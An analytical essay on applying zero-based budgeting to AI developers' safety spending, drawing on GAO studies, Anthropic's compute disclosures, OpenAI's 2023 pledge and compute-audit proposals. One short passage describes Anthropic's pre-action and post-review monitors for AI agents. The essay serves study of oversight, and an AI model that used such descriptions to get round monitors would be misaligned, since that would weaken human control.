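# Zero-based budgeting for AI developers' safety spending

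## How zero-based budgeting works

Under zero-based budgeting, managers must justify every activity, old or new, before it gets any money for the coming period. Most organisations use an easier method, starting from last year's amounts and debating only the changes. Peter Pyhrr, a manager at the electronics company Texas Instruments, developed zero-based budgeting in 1969, and the US federal government adopted it in 1977. American writers of the time called it "zero-base" budgeting.

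If a company that builds advanced AI applied zero-based budgeting to its safety team, the team would have to justify its entire budget from zero each year. Someone would have to write down what the money buys and what would go wrong without it. But the team could also lose its funding in any year because nobody could estimate the cost of a disaster that has not happened.

No AI developer has publicly described using zero-based budgeting for its safety work, and nobody seems to have published a proposal that one should. The evidence about the method comes from government offices and ordinary companies, so any conclusions about AI safety are inferred from their experience.

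### The base

The easier method is incremental budgeting, in which an organisation takes last year's figure for each programme and adjusts it for changes it can foresee, such as inflation, a new law or a new project. *Streamlining Zero-base Budgeting Will Benefit Decisionmaking* (1979), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes it this way. Suppose a programme received 10 million dollars last year and now asks for 10.6 million. The budget meeting will be about the extra 0.6 million. The other 10 million is the base, the funding that everyone expects to continue without review.

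Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966), in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, tested how regular this behaviour was in the US government. They compared agencies' requests with what Congress appropriated from 1947 through 1963, using evidence from more than half of the non-defence agencies. The totals came out much as if everyone had followed a few simple linear rules that stayed the same over time. The simplest rules of that kind fit on two lines:

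- request = *b* × last year's appropriation
- appropriation = *a* × request

Each rule also includes a random error for that year's unusual events. Putting the first rule into the second gives an appropriation of *a* × *b* times last year's. To take invented numbers, if an agency habitually asks for 10% more than it had (*b* = 1.10) and Congress grants 95% of the request (*a* = 0.95), the budget grows by 4.5% a year. Oddly, no term in such rules depends on what the programme achieves.

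The figures would look the same if reviewers had examined a programme every year and found it sound each time, so a good fit does not prove that nobody looked at the base. Still, it is uncomfortable that someone can estimate the totals closely without knowing anything about results.

Critics had complained for decades about budgets that start from last year's spending. Kleiner (1977), in *An Analysis of Initial Efforts to Implement Zero-Base Budgeting*, a thesis for the US Air Force, quotes what E. Hilton Young wrote in 1924 about the temptation to take last year's estimate for granted: "Nothing could be easier, or more wasteful and extravagant." By Kleiner's figures, annual federal spending that received no current review grew from 55 billion dollars in 1966 to more than 165 billion in 1976. Kleiner adds that a manager who argues only about the increase assumes that last year's activities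 are still essential, that they run efficiently, and that they will still be worth their cost next year.

Still, the base saves a great deal of arguing, and a team that can count on most of its money can hire people and start work that takes three years. Anyone who wants to abolish the base has to show that the review is worth more than that stability.

### From Texas Instruments to Washington

The US Department of Agriculture tried a version of zero-based budgeting for its 1964 budget and abandoned it as a failure. The modern method is Pyhrr's. Texas Instruments used it for its 1970 budget, and Pyhrr described it in the *Harvard Business Review* at the end of that year. Jimmy Carter read the article shortly before becoming governor of Georgia. He announced in his inaugural address that Georgia would be the first state to budget this way, and he hired Pyhrr to set up the system.

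In a 1972 speech that Kleiner quotes, Pyhrr centred his definition on the requirement that each manager show "why he should spend any money at all". On 14 February 1977, President Carter ordered every federal agency to develop a zero-based system for the 1979 budget. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued the instructions on 19 April as Bulletin No. 77-9. The official definitions below come from that bulletin, which Kleiner reprints.

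### The procedure, step by step

An agency begins by dividing itself into decision units. A decision unit is a programme or part of an organisation that has its own budget and a manager who makes significant decisions about how much to spend and on what work. GAO's examples include an alcoholism programme, the copying of pamphlets, and research on one product line. The budget office warned agencies that units that are too small create too much paperwork for reviewers, while units that are too large hide important choices.

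Managers then decide what each unit is for and which indicators will measure its success. The budget office told agencies not to reject a desirable indicator just because it looked hard to measure, and to use indirect indicators until better data were available.

The unit's manager then writes the decision package, which is the unit's funding request. It must state the unit's purpose, the consequence of not funding it, the alternatives, and several funding levels. (In the federal version, each level had its own document of at most two pages, and the documents together made a "decision package set".) The manager does two separate analyses for the package. In the first, they compare different ways of reaching the objective, pick the best, and explain why they rejected the others. In the second, they work out what more or less money would buy using the chosen way.

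The funding levels are where the method differs most from an ordinary budget request:

- The **minimum level** is the lowest funding at which the activity is still worth running. Below it, in the budget office's words, the unit can make "no constructive contribution" to its objective. The manager need not find this level acceptable, and the unit need not fully meet its aims at this level.
- The **current level** is what it would cost to carry on with the present service and no major change of policy.
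- **Higher levels** add further increments, each with a statement of what it would achieve. A manager can also insert levels between the minimum and the current one.

The budget office required a minimum funding level below the current one unless the unit clearly could not operate on less. For the minimum level, the manager also had to state what would happen if the unit got no funding. For any level below the current one, the manager had to state which current activities the unit would have to stop. Incremental budgeting lets managers skip these questions, which are hard to answer honestly. *An Evaluation of the Initial Year of Zero-Base Budgeting* reports that most federal agencies avoided the work by setting the minimum at an arbitrary percentage of existing funding.

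Managers then rank individual funding levels rather than whole units, so that one unit's expansion can compete directly with another unit's survival. A unit's minimum level must rank above its own higher levels, because those levels build on the minimum, but it can rank below the higher levels of other units.

An invented example makes the mechanics easier to see. A county health department spent 7.4 million dollars last year: 4.0 million on an alcoholism programme, 2.8 million on a vaccination clinic and 0.6 million on printing pamphlets. It has the same 7.4 million to spend this year, and its director ranks the levels like this:

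| Rank | Funding level | Cost (millions of dollars) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alcoholism programme, minimum | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Clinic, minimum | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Alcoholism programme, up to current | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | Clinic, up to current | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 5 | Clinic, expansion | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| | *The money ends here* | | |
| 6 | Pamphlets, minimum | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 7 | Pamphlets, up to current | 0.2 | 8.0 |
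| 8 | Alcoholism programme, expansion | 0.9 | 8.9 |

The director draws a line where the money runs out and funds everything above it. The clinic grows and the pamphlets stop, although nobody proposed abolishing them. Under an incremental budget, the printers would almost certainly have received their 0.6 million again. If the county later finds another 0.4 million, the director moves the line down one row and restores a reduced pamphlet service without a new round of requests.

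In a large organisation, managers at every level merge the rankings from below into one list, and may revise, delete or add packages. To keep the list readable, a senior manager can combine several small units into one consolidated package. The budget office also allowed senior managers to skim the top of the list and study the bottom closely, because a change in the total budget affects the lowest-ranked items first. This saves time, but an activity that everybody ranks high may get very little scrutiny, much as if it still had a base.

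GAO interviewed managers in companies and in federal, state and local government and found that organisations using zero-based budgeting generally did not start from zero. Each assumed that a core of activities was necessary, exempted that core from review, and then set priorities and considered alternative funding levels for the rest. GAO therefore left starting from zero out of its own definition, which covers any systematic analysis in which managers examine present objectives and costs, consider other ways of doing the work, and rank the results.

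### What the method is supposed to achieve

People who recommend zero-based budgeting tend not to distinguish between three claims: that it cuts costs, moves money to better uses, and makes managers answerable for what they spend. An organisation could get any one of these benefits without the others.

Zero-based budgeting became popular mainly because it promised to cut costs. Carter told the agencies in a memorandum that by working together under the new system "we can reduce costs", and GAO thought the publicity had led voters to expect lower taxes. But nothing in the procedure lowers the total. The health department, for example, spends 7.4 million dollars in both years. A ranked list makes it easier to cut because it shows what would go first, but whoever sets the total has to decide to cut. *An Evaluation of the Initial Year of Zero-Base Budgeting* found no significant savings in the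 federal government's first year with the method, and notes that savings had not been the purpose.

The claim that zero-based budgeting moves money to better uses depends on the ranking. One of the budget office's stated aims was a credible rationale for shifting resources, "especially from old activities" to new ones, and the same evaluation found that agencies had moved money to higher-priority activities. This is real but limited evidence for the method, because an activity's priority is the rank its managers gave it. The finding shows that agencies acted on their rankings, but not that they ranked well. Kleiner concedes that the method supplies information in an orderly form but cannot make anyone choose correctly.

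The packages make managers answerable for their spending. In each one, a manager commits to producing a certain result with a certain sum, and someone can check a year later whether that happened. This works only if someone does check, and if the indicator in the package tracks what matters. It does not require ranking the packages or, strictly, starting from zero. A company could demand a full written justification from one department, review it on its own, and leave the total unchanged.

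This last claim matters most for AI safety spending. Few critics complain that AI developers spend too much on safety. What the spending achieves is harder to establish, and a written package with a named manager and a stated result would at least give a reviewer something to test. If anything, the cost-cutting claim counts against the method here, because a firm that adopts it to save money will look for savings in the safety budget too.

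### What a developer would be budgeting for

Pyhrr and other advocates recommended the method for discretionary activities rather than for all spending. An activity is discretionary in this sense if a manager can identify some relation between its cost and benefit, "even if that relationship is highly subjective" (quoted in Kleiner). Research and development is a usual example, so safety research would seem to qualify, but the test is loose and there is little in the literature to tighten it. *Two Theories of Zero-Base Budgeting* criticizes people for mistaking a set of techniques for a theory of where those techniques work, and argues that indirect costs and discretionary government spending each need their own theory. A safety team at a private company does not fit neatly into either category, because the company may book it as an indirect cost while much of the benefit goes to the public.

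Safety spending covers several activities. A safety activity is work that a developer pays for mainly to prevent harm from its AI systems. Evaluations test what a system can do, what it tends to do, and what people can make it do. Safeguards are barriers around a model in use, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Monitoring means checking what systems do in operation, especially AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes two monitors at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One checks an agent's action beforehand and can stop it, and the other reviews finished work and sends the most pressing cases to human reviewers. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's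 behaviour from its internal workings. Security work protects models and the systems that run them from theft and tampering. Anthropic has built a prototype of its main workflows under what it calls extreme security practices. Outside assessment gives independent evaluators enough access to check a developer's own account. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place such evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

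## What happened where zero-based budgeting was tried

After the Department of Agriculture's failed trial, Georgia and then the federal government adopted zero-based budgeting under Carter, and several other states and companies took it up in the 1970s. Most of the evidence comes from asking participants what they thought of it. None of the main studies compared similar organisations with and without the method, so they show more about how much work it took than about whether it improved how money was allocated.

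### Savings

In April 1962, the Department of Agriculture gave its agencies six weeks to justify all their programmes from the ground up for the 1964 budget. A programme's age would not count as a justification, and even a law requiring the programme might not.

Aaron Wildavsky, who helped develop the linear budget rules described earlier, and Arthur Hammann interviewed 57 managers who had worked closely on the exercise and found that it had changed very little. One agency discovered that it was spending too much on files, and the department cut 100,000 dollars from an obsolete research programme. Staff had spent an estimated 180,000 hours, about a year's work for 90 people, on reports that their superiors largely ignored. The research cut saved about 56 cents for each of those hours, so even if the saving recurred every year, it would have taken a long time to pay for the review.

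This was a poor test, though, because managers had no significant training and little guidance, and Pyhrr's procedure for ranking funding levels did not exist yet. One budget officer said that a real examination of his programmes would take at least a year. Most managers used the six weeks to collect data supporting what they were already doing, and many cited the laws they had been instructed not to rely on.

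Carter credited zero-based budgeting with cutting $55 million from Georgia's spending plans without a significant loss of services. In his *Memorandum for the Heads of Executive Departments and Agencies on Zero-Base Budgeting* (1977), he gave Georgia's success as the reason for extending the method to the federal government. But a cut in spending plans is weak evidence that the method worked, because departments often ask for more than they expect to get and governors trim their requests under any system. George Minmier, who studied the Georgia system independently, found elements of both success and failure and would not call it either. Robert Anthony, a critic of the method, thought it was probably better than the antiquated process it replaced, but added that almost any change would have been an improvement.

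The first federal budget under zero-based budgeting had about the same total that incremental budgeting would have produced. According to *The Road from ZBB* (1978), an article in *Public Administration Review*, the 1979 budget projected $40 billion of growth, and all but $8 billion of it came from inflation and mandatory increases in workload. One budget is limited evidence, especially when the law fixes so much of the spending in advance.

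GAO heard much the same from companies and governments in its 1979 study. Zero-based budgeting sometimes revealed a more efficient way of working, but cuts more often came from outside pressure, such as a tax revolt or a fall in the market. At one fast-growing corporation, top managers wanted to reduce production costs, but their staff used the new packages to justify hiring more people. A safety team that has to write down what it would do with more money may well get more, so the method does not have to threaten its budget.

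The best case for zero-based budgeting as a way of cutting spending comes from San Mateo County, California. In 1978 the county prepared one budget in case voters passed Proposition 13, a ballot measure limiting property taxes, and another in case they rejected it. The measure passed, and the loss of revenue forced the county to make cuts. When the state later sent aid, the county used its priority rankings to decide what to restore. Its final budget was 83% of the previous year's, and the net reductions fell on lower-priority work.

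Kraft Heinz, the American food company, is probably the best-known corporate user of zero-based budgeting. The investment firm 3G Capital, known for the method, helped create the company through a merger in 2015 and pursued large cost savings there. In 2019 Kraft Heinz wrote down its brands and other assets by 15.4 billion dollars. Many people blamed the cost-cutting for weakening the brands, but shoppers' tastes were changing too, and one company's history is not enough to separate the two causes.

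The company's accounts had a less ambiguous problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, found that staff had recorded supplier discounts before the company had earned them, which made its costs look lower than they were. Kraft Heinz corrected $208 million of these supposed savings and in 2021 paid $62 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. When a company pushes hard for one number, some managers will find ways to report it, even though zero-based budgeting does not require anyone to falsify a contract.

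### Moving money to better uses

*An Evaluation of the Initial Year of Zero-Base Budgeting* provides the strongest evidence that the method changed how money was allocated. It covered ten departments and six agencies that together held 74% of the federal government's $560 billion in budget authority, and scored each on eleven criteria. The agencies considered the method an effective way to allocate limited resources. They rated priority ranking as its most useful part, followed by managers' participation in decisions, then trade-offs within and across programmes.

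The evaluation had impressive coverage but relied on what agencies had told the Office of Management and Budget, which had issued their instructions. Agencies had good reason to tell that office that the president's new system was working. Carter also praised the process in his *Memorandum From the President on Zero-Base Budgeting* (1978), telling agency heads that it had helped him choose among worthy programmes, though some agencies had done better than others.

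Georgia did not significantly reallocate its money under zero-based budgeting, and its rankings failed when the available money changed, which is when they should have been most useful. When more money became available in 1974, Carter asked departments for new packages instead of funding more from the existing rankings. When the state then expected less money for its 1975 budget, almost all departments had to submit new rankings. A budget analyst explained that departments rank their packages differently when they expect a different amount of money.

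Activities can be hard to rank when they depend on each other. An AI developer might rank a system that flags suspicious behaviour above the staff who investigate the flags. If its budget covers the system but not the staff, it pays for flags that nobody investigates. It might then do better to drop both and fund something else. Federal agencies also reported trouble ranking interrelated activities, so the problem was not limited to Georgia.

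GAO found no company or government that seriously weighed costs against benefits when ranking packages. It had expected companies to do this better than governments, since they can measure profit. It suggested that they might not have because they used the method only for service work that was about as hard to measure as the government's. Some managers also manipulated the rankings by hiding unnecessary activities inside high-priority packages, or by ranking their own favourite projects high and other people's low.

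Texas Instruments tried to discourage this kind of gaming. It rewarded a manager who found a better way to do the work and proposed cutting the budget by half. If reviewers found something unnecessary in a manager's top-ranked packages, the company moved that manager's funding line down a little. Most organisations in GAO's study had no such incentives. Many tied a manager's position to the number of staff or the amount of money they controlled, so a manager who reported waste would have been arguing for a lower position.

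### Work that is hard to measure

Managers can be held accountable for a package only if someone can check whether it delivered the promised result. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997), a review of federal budget reforms since 1950, cites an analysis that found that fewer than half of the Carter-era packages it examined had any quantified information about accomplishments, workload or unit costs. The rules told agencies to rank packages even without performance information. The need to finish packages by the budget deadline soon overwhelmed the effort to measure results.

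Where managers had numbers, the numbers often measured the wrong thing. An official in one state police department told GAO's interviewers in 1979 that the department counted traffic accidents and violations in each patrol area. These counts did not adjust for differences in population or traffic, so they could not show which areas needed more police. A developer that counts the dangerous requests its filters block would have a similar problem. The count might rise because the filters improved, because more people were using the model, or because more of them were trying to misuse it.

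Even a good measure of results may not show what caused them. Under an earlier federal reform, officials wanted to assess Upward Bound, a programme meant to improve the skills and motivation of high-school students from poor families. They could see which students did well, but they could not separate the programme's effect from everything else in the students' lives. This problem is worse for safety work, because a developer would expect a year without a disaster whether its safeguards had worked or nothing dangerous had come up.

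Dividing work by process instead of purpose made things worse. One federal agency used the categories from its existing budget as decision units, including one for developing regulations. Its rankings became meaningless because "developing regulations" could mean anything from preventing deaths to revising a form. If an AI developer made "evaluations" a single unit, tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons would be in the same package as routine checks of its politeness.

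Senior staff at the Office of Management and Budget told GAO that the method added nothing where managers already used good performance measures to make decisions. If they were right, zero-based budgeting contributes least where results are easy to measure. The other evidence shows that it also works poorly when results are hard to measure. It may be most useful between these extremes, where nobody has a reliable number but a manager can still say what the work is for and what would stop without it. Much safety work probably fits this description.

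### The cost of the review

The most consistent complaint is about effort. According to GAO, one federal agency wrote 4,478 packages for its 751 decision units, using more than 90,000 sheets of paper. That is about 20 sheets per package, although the official limit was two pages. Before zero-based budgeting, the agency's whole budget had taken about 22,500 pages. A company reported needing 19 more staff-years to do the work. At another federal agency, almost the entire budget staff left after the first year.

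Much of this paperwork went unread. Pyhrr acknowledged that Georgia's 10,000 packages were too many for the governor to review. Anthony calculated that if Carter had spent four hours a day on them for two months, he would have had about one minute for each. Carter instead relied on summaries from his budget staff and concentrated on policy questions, new programmes and major increases or decreases. A governor would look at largely the same things under an ordinary incremental budget.

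The paperwork also displaced the thinking it was supposed to record. Managers had to compare different ways of doing their work while preparing funding levels and filling in forms, and they usually neglected the comparison to meet the deadline. The few organisations that GAO considered successful mostly separated these tasks. They chose between approaches months before the budget was due, with little paperwork, and then asked only for the information reviewers needed. GAO counted an organisation as successful if the method had an undisputed role in its budget decisions and people at various levels thought the resulting changes had worked, which measures satisfaction more than results. Yet GAO found few successes, even though it had chosen its three main federal agencies partly because they had reported success with the method.

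Several people who had been through a full review thought it was worth doing, but not every year. In the Department of Agriculture, even the managers who liked the experiment suggested repeating it about every five years. Officials in one section of Boeing, who used the method mainly to get an overview of their activities, told GAO the same, saying that too little changed from year to year to justify the cost. GAO's *Budget Formulation* (1980), based on case studies of ten federal programmes, recommended that the budget office consider fully reviewing selected programmes in rotation.

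A developer's safety team is far smaller than a federal department and would not need thousands of decision packages. But the people who could write a credible package about an evaluation are often the people who run it, so each hour they spend on budgeting is an hour taken from safety work. Reviewing only some activities each year, in rotation, would reduce the time lost. A five-year rotation is probably too slow for AI, where a test can become too easy within months, but a developer could review the activities that have changed most and leave the others for later.

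### How the base survived

Georgia also had an exempt core like the one GAO found elsewhere. The state told departments to prepare packages totalling between 80% and 115% of their previous appropriation. Before the first budget cycle ended, reviewers had agreed to give the first 80% only a cursory look. Anthony pointed out that 80% is far from zero, and that amounts above it are increments, as they would be above any other base.

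His criticism of the name is fair, but it overlooks how much more of the budget the new rule opened to debate. Suppose a Georgia department received $10 million last year. Under the new rule, reviewers would leave the first $8 million alone and debate everything between $8 million and $11.5 million. In the incremental example given earlier, they would debate only an extra $0.6 million.

San Mateo County deliberately started above zero. It set its minimum level at 80% of current funding and added steps of 4%, which had worked better than the other sizes it tested. Even the organisations that GAO considered successful did not start from zero, so keeping a base does not mean a review has failed. It may help make the review manageable.

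A minimum budget set as a percentage is unrelated to the work it pays for. The first-year evaluation warns that the federal agencies' percentage-based minimums may have prevented any real zero-based analysis. A safety team that loses 20% of its budget might manage with fewer tests, or it might lose the only person who knows how to run the most important test, or the compute to run it at all. Finding out which requires the analysis that the percentage lets people skip. In 1980 GAO asked the budget office to tell agencies which programmes needed a full analysis of the minimum level and which should lose their protected status as part of the "core". The office never did so, because the executive branch dropped zero-based budgeting.

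### The end of the federal system and later revivals

Ronald Reagan's administration ended the federal system in 1981. The Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, citing the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that Reagan had tried to continue it but decided that it cost too much and took too long. This account is second-hand, but it fits what agencies had been saying since the first year.

GAO gives a deeper reason in its 1997 review. The executive branch had designed the system without Congress, which controls federal spending. The system's decision units often did not match congressional committees' categories, so agencies had to convert their figures or prepare a second budget. Congress received some of the packages but found them too long and unfamiliar to be much use. But presenting several funding levels and involving programme managers in the budget proved useful.

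An AI company would avoid some of this trouble because the executives who ask for the packages also control the money. But a regulator or outside investor who wanted to use the packages could end up in the same position as Congress, with a lot of paperwork organised around someone else's decisions.

Georgia brought zero-based budgeting back in 2012 after about three decades (Lauth, 2014, *Zero-Base Budgeting Redux in Georgia*). This time the state reviewed only some agencies and programmes each year instead of everything at once. The budget offices of the state House and Senate chose which ones, under the Georgia Code's *Zero-base budgeting; intent; departmental priority lists* (2018). This gave the legislature a role in the process, which the federal version had failed to do. The Georgia provision expired in June 2020.

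The UK government returned to zero-based budgeting for its 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. The Treasury, the UK finance ministry, told departments to examine their spending line by line, for the first time in 17 years. An early example it gave of poor value was a 6.5-million-pound scheme that placed social workers in schools. An evaluation had found no evidence that the scheme improved social care outcomes. Reviewers could use that finding because social care outcomes occur often enough to count, but nobody can run the same kind of trial on a safeguard against a disaster that has never happened.

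The review also covered government work on AI safety. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its budget should have gone through the same process as the rest of the department's. The Treasury published each department's allocation and efficiency plan, but not the detailed requests behind the figures. The institute does not appear to have explained publicly what it would stop doing with less money or add with more.

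## What AI developers disclose about safety spending, and what they count

A decision package must show what an activity costs at its current level. Almost nobody outside the AI developers knows that figure for their safety work. The most specific public number is Anthropic's estimate that safety research used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips and is often the largest cost of AI research.

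### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic released the estimate in September 2026, together with measurements of how much of its research AI now leads and how closely it oversees its AI agents. It chose to measure compute partly because outsiders can check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips and the hours they run leave records, unlike the thought a researcher gives to safety. *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic also published its method and encouraged other developers to release comparable information.

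The estimate covers 13 to 20 July. According to IT之家, Anthropic's 6% figure excludes work that improves both a model's abilities and its safety, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. The company therefore calls the estimate conservative. It adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure its overall effort on safety.

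Because of the omissions, the figure does undercount what helps safety. The point about need is harder to judge. An interpretability researcher may study a finished model for months on a few chips, while one training run can occupy tens of thousands. But researchers design experiments to fit the chips they can get. If a safety team could never get enough compute to train its own test models, its low usage would look like low need.

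Anthropic's data for the same week also show that safety accounted for about 12% of the compute used for AI-run research and development, compared with 6% of all research and development compute. Together, the percentages imply that AI-run work used no more than about half of all research and development compute, because otherwise its safety portion alone would exceed the total for safety. An admirer of the company could quote the 12% and a critic the 6% from the same data.

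Safety's share of compute can also change while the amount of safety work stays the same. If a developer uses 60 of its 1,000 units of compute on safety research and then starts a training run that needs another 500 units, the safety share drops from 6% to 4%. Readers cannot tell from one week's figure whether Anthropic was in the middle of such a run or between runs. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down, and it plans to let outside evaluators placed inside the company monitor those numbers.

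### What 6% might cost

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of data and estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The July week falls in that quarter. If the 6% held throughout, and if all of that money went to research and development, safety research used at most:

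$10 billion × 0.06 = $600 million

The real figure is lower, because the 6% applies only to research and development, and a share of the compute served customers. How much lower depends on that share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) reports that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic's split were similar, subtracting the customer share of at most 27% would leave at least $438 million. The figure would be lower still if some chips sat idle or did internal work unrelated to research, or if safety researchers used older, cheaper chips than everyone else.

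*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the quarter as $16.8 billion, so $600 million is about 3.6% of it. The $600 million excludes staff, the classifiers and the mixed-purpose work. A hypothetical safety staff of 500 people, each costing $1 million a year, would add $125 million a quarter.

Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling each year, from $433 million in 2023. At a constant 6% share, safety research would have used at most $26 million of compute in 2023, and its budget would have quadrupled every year since without anyone having to make a new case for the increase. In the federal budgets that Davis and colleagues studied, people at least argued about the increase. A reviewer could reasonably ask what last year's safety team would do with four times the budget.

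### The prospectus and the benefit report

Companies that want to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, which contains a prospectus for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development spending, but they do not require it to break that total down by purpose.

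Anthropic does not seem to have volunteered a separate line for safety. Gan draws on the filing, but the 5% of all compute that Gan assigns to safety is a scenario assumption, calibrated to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, lists ten main takeaways that cover the company's cash, profits and compute commitments, but no safety budget. This evidence is indirect, since a safety figure could be in a table that neither writer had reason to mention.

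Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus downplays how much Anthropic would give up for safety, because the company wants to sound normal to investors. If so, a prospectus is an awkward source of information about safety spending. But it has an advantage over a blog post, because a company faces legal liability for misleading investors in a prospectus.

The filing also shows why a base is hard to find. In a passage Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "fungible", meaning that it can shift the same supply between serving customers, meeting its own internal needs, and studying and building models. It says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. Safety research may therefore have no standing allotment of chips unless somebody sets one aside. Without one, its share in any week depends on many separate decisions about whose job runs next.

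Long contracts also make it harder to save money by cutting safety compute. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. When the county health department in the earlier example stopped printing pamphlets, it could spend the money elsewhere. A developer that cuts its safety compute still owes its suppliers the same amount, so the cut only frees chips for another team. A zero-based review of compute would therefore mostly be about who gets the chips, and it would be useful to compare safety work with whatever else those chips could run.

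Anthropic (2026) has also published a *Public Benefit Report*, which it intends to repeat every year. The report assesses the company against five goals, the first of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. Its headings follow those goals, and none covers spending. A stated goal is a good start for a decision package, but a reviewer would also need to know what the company spent on it.

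### The other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published an equivalent of Anthropic's 6%. Outsiders can estimate how much compute some of them have; Epoch AI, for example, estimates that OpenAI was using around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. But they cannot see whether a chip is running a safety evaluation or an experiment in faster training. Safety spending at Google's and Meta's AI labs is even harder to estimate, because the labs' costs are included in the accounts of much larger businesses.

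Anthropic is the only company to have published a figure, so its number is easy to misuse: 6% sounds small, and readers have nothing to compare it with. The lack of figures from other developers does not show that they spend less. A developer deciding whether to publish its own figure might notice that people can currently criticise only Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this work, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI has not published an account of how it carried out the pledge.

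Both left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. That summer OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the company.

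Altman's version covers much more work than the original, which covered only the research problem of aligning superintelligence. "Safety efforts" could include the filters on a chatbot. OpenAI could therefore fall far short of its 2023 promise and still meet the version Altman described in 2024. Without a published definition, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is meeting the original promise or only the later one. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still publish a full account.

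The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Suppose the compute secured by 2023 came to 100 units a year, and take the generous reading that safety would get 20 units in each of the four years:

| Year | Total compute | Pledged to safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
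| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2024 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

On the less generous reading, in which 20 units is the total for all four years, the share in 2026 is below 0.2%. These figures measure spending, and a dollar buys more computation each year, so the share of actual computation would be smaller still. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, since a company can secure chips years before they arrive.

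A decision package in 2023 would have settled these points at the start by specifying the amount for the year, the manager and which work counted. A year later, a reviewer could have compared the compute delivered with the compute promised. Instead, the public learned of the dispute through resignations and anonymous sources.

### Work that serves both safety and sales

Even a developer that wants to report honestly has to decide how to count work that has more than one purpose. The standard example is training a model to follow instructions. A model that does what people ask is less likely to cause harm by misunderstanding them, and it is also a better product. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned with alignment did much to develop this technique,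 and it helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

The safety share a developer reports can depend more on how it counts mixed work than on how much safety research it does. Suppose a hypothetical developer uses 1,000 units of research compute in a week, with 60 going to work that only helps safety, 100 to mixed work (training a model to follow instructions) and 840 to everything else. It reports 6% if it leaves the mixed work out of its safety total, as Anthropic did, 16% if it counts all the mixed work as safety, and 11% if it counts half. Anyone who proposes a fixed share of spending for safety has to decide first how to count mixed work.

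The definition of a safety activity depends on what the work is mainly for. This test helps with many cases, but it is weak here because a manager decides what to write down as the main purpose, and the people training the model may sincerely disagree about why they are doing it.

### Logging, classifying and auditing compute

Several people connected with the AI Futures Project have proposed a way to make these choices visible. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that AI companies should regularly report how they use their compute, with outside auditors verifying the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a detailed procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

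The proposal's main aim is to slow AI development by limiting the compute used to make models more capable, and accounting for safety spending is a by-product. The proposal is also new. Larsen and Dean (2026), introducing it on the project's blog, write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Log.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours it used. For a research job, the log also includes the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
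2. **Classify.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, then uses AI systems and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle.
3. **Disclose.** It publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.
4. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

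Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an example disclosure:

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

A company could draw several safety figures from this table. Non-capabilities research is 4% of all compute. It is 4 out of 68, or about 6%, of research and development compute, which happens to match Anthropic's estimate. Adding the safeguard classifiers raises the figure to 8% of all compute, or 11% of the compute used for research and classifiers together. If the company publishes the whole table, readers can work out which figure it chose and which ones it left out.

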